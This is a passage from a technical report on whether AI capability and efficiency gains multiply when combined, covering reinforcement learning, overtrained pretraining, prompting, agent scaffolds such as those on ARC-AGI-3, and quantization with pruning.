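|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The trained model is seven times as good on the first attempt but can no longer solve the second problem at all. A forecaster would find a large gain when measuring single attempts but a loss when measuring 100. When a checker can easily pick out a correct answer, reinforcement learning and repeated attempts overlap heavily, because both draw on solutions the base model can already find. Without a checker, the single-attempt gain matters much more, since users can't tell which of 100 answers is right.

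Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The same pattern appeared in coding, where guessing rarely passes every test. Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems in a school mathematics dataset. For 24 of the 25 problems the base model answered correctly, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. However, models trained on the outputs of a stronger model outperformed their base model at every number of attempts, so some kinds of post-training do add abilities.

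Several researchers have replied that reinforcement learning can also add abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this claim in its title. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which trained models combined functions in ways the base model could not, and they offer an explanation for the disagreement. In their arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of two to ten steps, which the base model had seen in pretraining and could nearly always solve within 128 attempts. But training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on harder ones, by up to 42%. Training on problems that were far too hard for the base model gave no such gain.

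The chess experiments support part of this explanation. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Reinforcement learning barely changed the share of puzzles that the larger models solved within 16 attempts, and more pretraining often raised that share further than more reinforcement learning did.

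Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, would give a different result. Their finding is good evidence that the public recipes of early 2025 mainly improved reliability on familiar kinds of problem, but not that all reinforcement learning is limited in this way.

### Pretraining for too long

More pretraining can also make later training less successful. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of the public model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and trained each to follow instructions. Before this tuning, the versions with more pretraining did better. Afterwards, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on science questions, than the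 version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

Overall, after tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed at the same level as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Half of its pretraining compute had therefore improved the base model but not the tuned one. If the gains had multiplied, doubling the pretraining should have helped as much after tuning as before.

The versions came from a single training run, so they also differed in their learning rates when pretraining stopped. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero at the end of every run. When they then added random noise to the parameters, the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed the added damage, but eventually the damage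 grew faster than the benefit. The same pattern appeared when they tuned the models on mathematics, code and other tasks with a fixed learning rate. Smaller adjustments during tuning reduce the damage but can limit how much the model learns. A later paper, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), examines the role of the learning rate.

This kind of interference probably requires very long pretraining relative to the size of the model. The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while the usual rule is 20 per parameter. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. But developers do train small commercial models for a long time. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

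Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, so it is unknown whether very long pretraining harms it in the same way. Shen and colleagues' mathematics model improved faster under reinforcement learning after longer pretraining, but it was pretrained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the level at which OLMo-1B began to decline.

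## Prompts, tools and scaffolds, alone, combined and on newer models

Developers can also improve a finished model with little or no further training, by changing its prompt, giving it tools or running it inside a scaffold. These improvements are cheap and new ones appear constantly, so forecasters are especially tempted to multiply them. In their 2023 survey, Davidson and colleagues found that a single technique usually gave a gain of 5x to 30x on the benchmarks it suited. The one-time cost was under 10% of the cost of pretraining in every case, and often under 0.1%. Their examples include:

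| Technique | How it works | Estimated gain | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | The prompt includes some solved examples | over 26x on a set of language tests, about 2x on two others | 5x to 50x |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | The prompt encourages the model to reason step by step | about 9x on two sets of mathematics problems | up to 10x |
| Toolformer | The model learns to call a calculator, a search engine and three other tools | over 20x on facts, mathematics and dates, none on translation | unchanged |
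| Verification | A second model scores 100 candidate answers and submits the best | over 26x on mathematics word problems | 200x |

One of their cases combines several techniques in AlphaCode, a DeepMind model that writes programs for coding contests. Its developers added six techniques in sequence to a version with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Two of the techniques accounted for nearly all of the increase, and another lowered the score from 7.7% to 6.8% when they added it. Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain from the whole package at more than 6x, because a model trained with a sixth of the compute solved 7.5% with all six techniques, compared with 6.7% for the larger model without them.

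### A discount for overlap

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate how such gains combine. They did the work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. They wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model could become as people found better ways to use it.

They first guessed each technique's gain on an "average task", then combined the techniques within each of five categories. If they thought a smaller gain overlapped with a larger one, they raised the smaller gain to a power below 1. For tools, they guessed 8x for web browsing, 7x for Toolformer and 2x for text retrieval. They raised Toolformer's gain to the power of 0.3, and text retrieval's to the power of 0.2 because it is very similar to browsing. The total for tools is therefore about 8 × 7^0.3 × 2^0.2, or 16x.

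To combine the categories, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and raised each one to a smaller power than the last:

total gain = C0 × C1^0.6 × C2^0.36 × C3^0.216 × C4^0.13

Each exponent is 0.6 times the one before. Their final category totals give:

| Category | Total | Exponent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for further training | 169x | 1 | 169x |
| Choosing among several answers | 161x | 0.6 | 21x |
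| Prompting | 45x | 0.36 | 3.9x |
| Scaffolding | 44x | 0.216 | 2.3x |
| Tools | 16x | 0.13 | 1.4x |

The contributions multiply to about 45,000x, whereas the undiscounted totals multiply to about 860 million x. The discount reduces the combined gain from 8.9 orders of magnitude to 4.7, or by nearly half.

Lifland and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.6 by judgement, after weighing arguments for more and less overlap and checking a few combinations. With the same category totals, an exponent of 0.3 would give about 1,200x and an exponent of 0.8 about 2.4 million x. They also tested how the choice affects the yearly trend, which ranged from 0.6 orders of magnitude a year with an exponent of 0.3 to 1.6 with an exponent of 0.8. A discount exponent can also be applied to r, the returns to software research, and the result would be just as sensitive to the value chosen.

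The formula has weaknesses that no choice of exponent would fix. It discounts a category according to its size rather than how much it overlaps with the others. Tools get the largest discount because their total is the smallest, even though a web browser can supply facts that choosing among a model's answers cannot. The result also depends on how the categories are drawn. A single category worth 10,000x counts in full, but splitting it into two independent categories worth 100x each reduces the total to about 1,600x. With an exponent below 1, the formula also can't give a joint gain above the product of the separate gains, so it rules out complementarity by assumption.

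Some of the inputs are also doubtful. Lifland and colleagues put the gain from web browsing at 20x for answering questions, then multiplied by two-fifths to allow for tasks where it helps less, which gave 8x. If a technique gives 20x on two-fifths of tasks and no gain on the rest, the average in orders of magnitude is only 3.3x. Their total for data also rises from 30x to 134x at a step where the exponent is zero and should have left the total unchanged. Correcting that apparent error would reduce the final estimate from 45,000x to about 19,000x.

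Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take their numbers too seriously. They called for experiments that run many combinations of techniques on the same model, and said such evidence was "surprisingly absent from published research literature".

### ReAct and LATS

In ReAct, a model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searching for a document. LATS, the tree search described earlier, can use ReAct at each step. Lifland and colleagues expected LATS to have made ReAct redundant, but the gains from the two appeared to combine fully on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

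They converted the scores into compute using only two models. GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA and had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train, so they treated every 15 points as a tenfold gain:

| System | Points above plain prompting | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 9 | 10^(9/15), about 4x |
| LATS | 39 | 10^(39/15), about 400x |
| Both | 49 | 10^(49/15), about 1,800x |

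The two separate gains multiply to about 1,600x, slightly less than the combined gain, so the interaction ratio is slightly above 1. This apparent complementarity comes from one benchmark point, because the separate improvements of 9 and 39 points add up to 48, one point less than the combined improvement. As noted earlier, a straight-line conversion always turns point improvements that add into efficiency gains that multiply.

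The baseline is uncertain too. Davidson and colleagues also reported 400x for LATS on HotpotQA, also based on a 39-point difference, but they measured from ReAct's score of 32 to LATS's score of 71. If 400x is the gain over ReAct, then 4x and 400x are successive steps, like the speedrun records, and multiplying them doesn't tell us whether the gains overlap. Either way, the result comes from one benchmark and one old model, so it can't support a general rule that gains from scaffolds multiply.

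### Step-by-step prompting after reasoning training

The value of a technique can also change as models improve. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that showing a model examples of step-by-step reasoning greatly improved its arithmetic, but only if the model was large, so the prompt and more pretraining were complements at that time.

Davidson and colleagues checked their estimate against newer results and found smaller gains on later models. Lifland and colleagues put the gain for these models at about 1.5x on several tasks, compared with over 9x in many of the original tests. They suggest that the older models had been trained on too little data for their size, so adding parameters helped them little and the prompt looked better by comparison.

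Developers then trained models to reason without being asked, mainly through reinforcement learning, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 always write out their reasoning before answering. *Semantic Deception* (2025) notes that even DeepSeek's V3, which is not a reasoning model, reasons step by step in its answers. These models already do what a prompt to think step by step asks for. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) repeats advice that such prompts may even make reasoning models perform worse, but does not test it.

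Gains can overlap when training makes a prompt unnecessary. Suppose the prompt gives 9x on an older model and reasoning training gives 10x, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. Multiplying them gives 90x. If the prompt adds nothing after the training, the joint gain is only 10x, and the interaction ratio is 10/90, or 0.11. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the prompt gain, the training gain and the joint gain on one model, but the prompt and the training clearly improve the model in much the same way.

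### Commercial coding agents and simple loops

Scaffolds for long tasks are harder to replace with training, because a model can't edit files or run programs without some software around it. Developers still have to decide how elaborate that software should be.

METR mainly measures a model by its time horizon, the length of tasks it completes 50% of the time, based on how long they take humans. METR usually runs models in one of two general scaffolds of its own. One, called ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Commercial coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have had far more engineering work than these scaffolds, and each developer optimises its agent for its own models.

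In February, METR (2026) tested whether this work lengthens the time horizon. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. To allow for chance, it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex did better than Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Early tests with several other models had also shown no major improvement.

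METR's tasks may have put the commercial agents at a disadvantage. The agents' designers expect a person to check in as they work, but nobody does in these tests, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. METR also thinks minor changes could improve its versions of both agents. To check whether Claude Code was running out of tokens, METR quadrupled the budget, which barely changed the result.

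METR compared one scaffold with another, never with no scaffold, so its results suggest that a simple loop provides most of the benefit, not that scaffolds are worthless. The choice of scaffold seemed to matter more on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a command-line environment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports public leaderboard scores for GPT-5 ranging from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool, to 49.6% in Codex. This was not a controlled experiment, so other settings may also have differed.

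### Seven models in three scaffolds

Agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next, so a difference between two scaffolds may be luck. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured this by repeating runs with nothing changed. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on problems from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. (Harness is another word for scaffold.)

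On the 45 hardest problems, rerunning the same model in the same scaffold changed the outcome on 13% of them (the median across pairs of runs). Switching to a different scaffold also changed 13%, while switching to a different model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) had earlier used the same approach, but without repeated runs. It tested each of two models with three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

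Liu and Han did find that particular pairings of scaffold and model had large effects, some positive and some negative. On 445 easier problems, OpenCode trailed the other scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B, probably because some of the model's responses exceeded a length limit and OpenCode did not ask it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest 45 problems, but by less than 2 points on the easier ones. A forecaster who multiplied OpenCode's gain on one of these models by the gain from switching to the other could get even the direction of OpenCode's effect wrong.

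They also ran Claude Opus 5 in altered versions of Claude Code. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, or going back to a version from a year earlier each changed the number of problems solved by at most one. The first two results are an example of overlap. An agent can edit files from the command line, and without the command line it can still inspect and change them with the other tools. Either set of tools therefore looks almost worthless when it alone is removed, but an agent with neither could hardly fix a bug.

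The effect of built-in reasoning may also depend on the scaffold. When Liu and Han switched off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, its success rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2 to 3 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Those two scaffolds may supply structure that the model otherwise has to work out through reasoning. However, the test had only 45 problems, so 11 points is five problems, and Liu and Han calculate that even a 13-point difference would be statistically significant only about half the time.

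Two other studies show how much the choice of model and scaffold matters. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three openly available models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. Unlike the other two models, Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in a scaffold called Pi than in the other two scaffolds. *Pairing Matters* (2026) found far larger differences when it ran each of three small coding models in six scaffolds on 100 bug-fixing tasks. One model's success rate varied by up to 44 points between scaffolds. At least one of those scaffolds ran without the tests it normally uses to check its answers, so the 44 points may overstate the difference between the scaffolds as people use them.

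### Weaker and stronger models

If scaffolds mainly compensate for a model's weaknesses, their gains should shrink as models improve. Several studies support this prediction. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared scaffolds on realistic workflows and, according to *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), found that weaker models are more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

In *HarnessX* (2026), one AI model repeatedly revised the scaffold in which another model worked. The weakest model tested, Qwen3.5-9B, usually gained the most. Its success rate on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 53% to 97%, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11 points. But on a customer-service benchmark where Qwen3.5-9B already scored 93.5%, it gained 1.1 points and the stronger GPT-5.4 gained 14.5. Gains seem to depend on how much room a model has to improve on the task, not on its general ability.

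Part of the gain from a revised scaffold may also come from extra inference. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites a finding that revised scaffolds do not reliably beat sampling more answers or refining one answer several times at the same budget. In that case, the gain would overlap with the gain from repeated attempts.

Other results point the opposite way. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes an experiment by Jason Starace with five models and three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that can require browsing and other tools. At the harder level, the most capable model gained the most from the scaffold, although Starace had predicted that better models would be less sensitive to it. The same paper describes a comparison of ten models by Hu and others. The gain from using OpenCode instead of mini-SWE-agent was smaller for more capable models on bug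 fixing, but larger for them on open-ended software projects.

A scaffold can also require more skill than a weak model has. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second copy of the model reviews every step that the first proposes and can replace it. Compared with an ordinary scaffold already improved by automated search, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1, but lowered the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's by 12. The weak model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and its changes did more harm than good. The review also made each attempt take about 2.4 times as long as in mini-SWE-agent.

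These comparisons also depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In Liu and Han's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B failed on about 21% of the easier problems in mini-SWE-agent and 30% in OpenCode. Claude Opus 5.5 failed on about 5% in Claude Code and 7% in mini-SWE-agent. The gap is 9 points for the weaker model and 2 for the stronger one, but in both cases the worse scaffold produced 1.4 times as many failures. The Opus difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so this doesn't establish that the scaffold mattered equally for both models. Still, a smaller gap in points is not enough to show that the scaffold had less effect.

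### Two scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent scaffold effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It scores higher if it needs fewer actions relative to human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

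ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. In this harness, a model can carry notes forward as it plays, but it must select what to record. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its own model. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and when the conversation grows too long, it replaces the history with a condensed version (called compaction).

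OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the problem in July, after the older GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. The official scaffold kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part. With retained reasoning and compaction enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens.

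ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both scaffolds at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The scaffolds differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. At maximum effort, the better scaffold also cost less to run, about $17,300 instead of $26,100, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games that the model solved in both scaffolds.

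The differences within the right-hand column are too small and irregular to show whether the better scaffold and more reasoning overlap or complement each other. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the Standard harness and only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, which suggests overlap, but the Provider Adapter had only 3.3 points left to gain. Maximum effort reduced the distance from a perfect score by a factor of 1.7 in the Standard harness and 2.4 in the Provider Adapter, which suggests mild complementarity. ARC Prize has no curve of score against training compute for these models, so nobody can convert the results into compute-equivalent gains.

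It is also unclear whether the better scaffold helps the newer model more. The most widely shared comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the lower score came from the Standard harness, so this comparison combines the gains from the model and the scaffold. OpenAI's test of the older model on the public games is a rough substitute for the missing result. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for that model, compared with 36 to 45 for the newer one on a different set of games. The older model gained more in proportion, since its score nearly tripled while GPT-6 Astra's was multiplied by 1.6 to 1.8.

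Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in it, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This suggests that a model doesn't have to be as strong as GPT-6 Astra to benefit from a scaffold. If independent tests confirm this, a good scaffold can close nearly all of the gap between two models that score very differently without it.

### What training replaces and what it makes more useful

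GPT-6 Astra's result is consistent with the history of step-by-step prompting, because retained reasoning and step-by-step prompts do different things. A prompt to reason step by step is an instruction about how to work, which training can turn into a habit. Retained reasoning gives the model information from earlier in the task, which training can't store in advance because it doesn't exist until the model starts playing. A stronger model also produces better plans and a more accurate picture of the game, so keeping them helps more.

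Training can make a model depend on its scaffold. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning retained and long conversations condensed, and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. The Standard harness removes features the model learned to rely on. The comparison is therefore a removal test, as when Gundlach and colleagues fitted old components into a modern transformer, and the loss of 36 to 45 points does not show how much the same features would add to a model trained without them. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on examples from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points in another, while the original models' scores varied far less between scaffolds. Because OpenAI's products already include these features, a forecaster who multiplies GPT-6 Astra's performance in Codex by a gain from context management would count that gain twice.

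Context management doesn't always matter this much. Mini-SWE-agent has none, so an attempt stops when its history exceeds the amount of text the model can read. This limit ended 11 of 45 attempts in one of Liu and Han's runs with Qwen3.8-27B, but most were on problems that the model also failed in scaffolds that condense the history. But Liu and Han also cite an experiment in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score when the model could read only 20,000 tokens at a time. The gain probably depends on the length of the task relative to the model's limit, so longer limits could also replace some context management.

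Checking an answer against outside evidence also seems hard to replace with training. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding models chains of 20 software requests, each building on the code left by the last. The models completed an average of 51% of the chains. They completed 59% when they were told after each failed request that their work had not passed hidden tests and were given one chance to repair it. The models could not supply this check themselves, because when asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

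Stronger models may also make better use of such a message. The message raised the share of failed tests that the model went on to repair from 30% to 60% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten at completing chains, and from 19% to 38% for Claude Fable 5. The stronger model gained more percentage points, but both shares doubled. A scaffold can provide this help only where someone has written reliable tests, and the extra repairs also increased the share of chains with a newly broken test by 3 to 9 percentage points.

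## Combining quantization, pruning and faster decoding

Many scaffolds improve answers by using more tokens, which makes each task more expensive. Engineers also try to make each token cheaper, mainly through quantization, pruning, speculative decoding and batching. The savings multiply only if the methods relieve different bottlenecks and if the damage some of them do to the model doesn't grow when they are combined.

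### What each method saves

To generate a token, a chip reads the model's weights (nearly all of its parameters) from memory and calculates with them. It also reads the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for the earlier text. When a chip serves one user, reading the weights usually takes much longer than the arithmetic.

Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chip reads the large model's weights once for several tokens. With batching, the chip works on many users' requests together and reads the weights once for all of them.

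| Method | Memory needed | Memory traffic per token | Arithmetic per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizing weights only | less | less | unchanged |
| Quantizing weights and activations | less | less | cheaper |
| Pruning | less | less | less, if the chip can skip zeros |
| Speculative decoding | slightly more | less | more |
| Batching | more, for the extra caches | less for weights, unchanged for caches | unchanged |

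Activations are the numbers that pass between layers. Quantizing only the weights saves no arithmetic, because the chip still multiplies in high precision.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that the bottleneck is arithmetic in pretraining, reading the weights in small-batch inference, and reading the cache in inference on long texts.

### Low precision as a smaller model

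Kumar and colleagues pretrained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They found that a model trained in low precision behaves like a smaller model trained in high precision. In the Chinchilla scaling law, they replaced the parameter count N with an effective count:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w, P_a and P_kv are the bits used for weights, activations and the key-value cache. Each γ is a fitted constant that measures how sensitive that part of the model is to low precision. In an invented example, if low-precision weights alone left 90% of the effective parameters and low-precision activations alone left 80%, using both would leave 72%.

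To test whether the factors multiply, they estimated the constants once from models with a single part in low precision and once from models with several such parts. Both sets predicted the losses about equally well, apart from some unstable runs at the lowest precisions. This is good evidence that the factors multiply at this scale, because the first set was estimated without any data on combinations.

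The formula also implies that the gain from low-precision training is the same at every compute budget. Suppose all three parts use P bits and the cost of arithmetic is proportional to P. Training at P bits instead of 16 then gives a compute-equivalent gain of

(16/P) × f(P)/f(16)

where f is the product of the three brackets. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the best training precision is 7 to 8 bits, and that going below 4 bits would require a model more than four times as large. Setting all three constants to about 4 reproduces both results. The gain is then about 1.4x for 8-bit training and less than 1.1x for 4-bit training, far below the 2x and 4x savings in bits. Actual gains would be smaller still, since halving the precision usually makes training less than twice as fast.

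### One measure for several kinds of compression

Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, extended this approach to pruning and to mixtures of pruning and quantization. They give each format a capacity ρ between 0 and 1, so that a compressed model with N parameters performs like an ordinary model with ρN. They found that they could predict the capacity from how accurately the format represents random numbers drawn from a normal distribution:

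ρ = L × [tanh(F × log_1/4(error))]^C

The error is the mean squared difference between the original numbers and their compressed versions. Ideally, each extra bit cuts this error to a quarter, so the logarithm is roughly a count of useful bits. The tanh function makes the capacity level off as bits are added. L, F and C are constants fitted once for each type of compression, so 3-bit and 4-bit versions of a format share them.

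The experiments used about 250 training runs, on models with 30 million to 200 million parameters. For quantization, the fitting error was 0.0021, compared with 0.0045 for Kumar and colleagues' formula. A law with a separately fitted capacity for each format had an error of 0.0019, so the single measure lost little accuracy.

When Panferov and colleagues combined methods, the joint capacity was close to the product of the separate capacities. This held for pruned weights with pruned activations, for weights that were both pruned and quantized, and for such weights with quantized activations. The differences were mostly 0.01 or less, but they grew with 2-bit quantization, where the capacity fell to about 0.1 or lower. The researchers attribute this to the training method, which works poorly under such extreme compression.

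If the fractions of capacity kept by each method multiply, so do the net savings in memory. Suppose 4-bit weights take a quarter of the space and keep 90% of the capacity, a gain of 3.6x in effective parameters per byte. Suppose pruning half the weights keeps 80%, a gain of 1.6x if we ignore the space needed to record which weights remain. Using both methods takes an eighth of the space and keeps 72% of the capacity, a gain of 5.76x, which is 3.6 × 1.6.

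The later paper *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses an effective parameter count that levels off as precision rises. But the capacity of a format may not be constant. In these laws, precision changes only the term for model size, so the damage from low precision can't depend on the amount of training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* that the damage grows with more data. They ran 268 experiments with 4-bit training on models of up to 595 million parameters, and confirmed their predictions on models with 973 million. Raising the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens increased the damage by 22% on average when both weights and activations had 4 bits, and by 43% when only the weights did.

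Their formula allows the damage to grow with training data, and this change cut the average error in predicting the damage from 19.3% to 5.2% for 4-bit weights. Panferov and colleagues trained every model on 100 tokens per parameter, so their tests couldn't isolate the effect of longer training. A capacity measured in a short training run may therefore be too high for a long one.

Chen and colleagues also found that the two kinds of damage overlap a little. Quantizing weights and activations together raised the loss by 0.906 times the sum of the separate increases, whereas multiplying capacities predicts slightly more than the sum. For example, if each change keeps 80% of the capacity and the scaling exponent is 0.3, each alone raises the model-size term of the loss by 6.9%, and both together should raise it by 14.3%. The 0.906 ratio gives 12.5%, equivalent to keeping 67% of the capacity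 instead of the expected 64%, which is a small difference for a forecaster.

### Pruning before quantizing

Quantization can interfere with pruning because it changes which weights look important. Two different weights may round to the same value, so a pruning program can no longer tell which one is smaller and should be removed. In *Effective Interplay between Sparsity and Quantization*, Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved that quantizing first can create more error in the weights than the sum of the separate errors. Pruning first avoids the problem for a common type of quantization that sets its rounding scale from the largest weight in each block. Pruning keeps that weight, so the scale doesn't change.

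Even in the better order, pruning and quantization together can cause more error in a layer's output than the sum of the errors each causes alone. The layer multiplies weights by activations, so errors in the pruned weights combine with rounding errors in the activations. The proof doesn't establish that this extra error always occurs.

Harma and colleagues tested both orders of pruning and quantizing on two language models, one with 125 million parameters and Llama 2 7B. With 8-bit integers and two of every four weights removed, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity (an exponential form of loss, where lower is better) of 9.37 when pruned first and 14.65 when quantized first. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because they fine-tuned the model before quantizing in one case and while quantizing in the other. But pruning first also gave smaller errors at every layer of the 125-million-parameter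 model without any fine-tuning.

They then used only the better order on four language models with 125 million to 8 billion parameters. For 40 combinations of model, pruning pattern and number format, they compared the joint increase in perplexity with the sum of the separate increases. The joint increase was larger than the sum in 31 cases, equal in three and smaller in six. The measured perplexity was within 2% of the perplexity predicted by the sum in 32 cases, so addition is usually a good approximation. The worst result was 13% above the prediction, for Llama 2 7B with a 6-bit format and two of every four weights removed. Multiplying the relative increases, which is equivalent to adding the increases in loss, would still have left a gap of 12%.

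These results contradict those of Panferov and colleagues less than they may seem to. Panferov and colleagues trained models under compression from the start, so the weights could adapt to pruning and quantization together. Harma and colleagues started with trained models, fine-tuned them with pruning and quantized them only afterwards. Compression methods seem more likely to combine predictably when the model has adapted to them during training.

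### Longer training and later quantization

Developers often train a small model for much longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. They may then quantize it to make it cheaper still. Kumar and colleagues found that these two savings conflict. They trained models in 16 bits, quantized the weights afterwards and modelled the added loss as

δ = C_T × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × e^(−P/γ_post)

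D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits after quantization, and the other symbols except N are fitted constants. The equation explained 97% of the variance in the added loss. Its exponents for data and model size were similar, so the added loss depends roughly on the number of training tokens per parameter. It also rises exponentially as P falls.

With enough training data, the damage from quantization grows faster than the original model improves, so more pretraining makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues observed this in models trained on up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter. Very long pretraining can similarly harm later tuning.

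Training a model in low precision makes later quantization less damaging, because the model has already adapted to rounding. Adding the full damage from each step would therefore count some of it twice. Kumar and colleagues combined the two effects in one law, which explained 90% of the variance across more than 1,000 measurements.

Newer work disputes the role of training data. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) tracks six families of public models during training, with up to 32 billion parameters and up to 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from quantization stayed fairly steady for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the developers lowered the rate at the end.

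They then repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with two learning-rate schedules. When the rate fell gradually throughout training, the damage increased with the amount of data, as before. When the rate stayed constant until a final drop, the damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one. More data alone therefore does not explain the original result.

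Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues suggest that lowering the learning rate moves the model into a region where small changes to its weights raise the loss more. Lowering the rate is also how developers get the best unquantized model, so they can reduce this conflict with quantization but not remove it entirely. In one test, averaging versions of the model saved during training produced a better 3-bit model than lowering the rate did, although the unquantized model was worse. Quantization also did less damage at a similar loss when the learning rate was higher.

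Chen and colleagues' result for 4-bit training is separate evidence that data matters. In their test, changing the peak learning rate had little effect on the damage. Long training and low precision therefore conflict in some training recipes, but Kumar and colleagues' exponents cannot be relied on to predict how large the conflict will be in a new model.

### Cutting the same cost twice

Even methods that do no damage can fail to multiply. Suppose reading memory takes 80% of the time and everything else takes 20%. Cutting memory traffic fourfold reduces the total time to

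80/4 + 20 = 40

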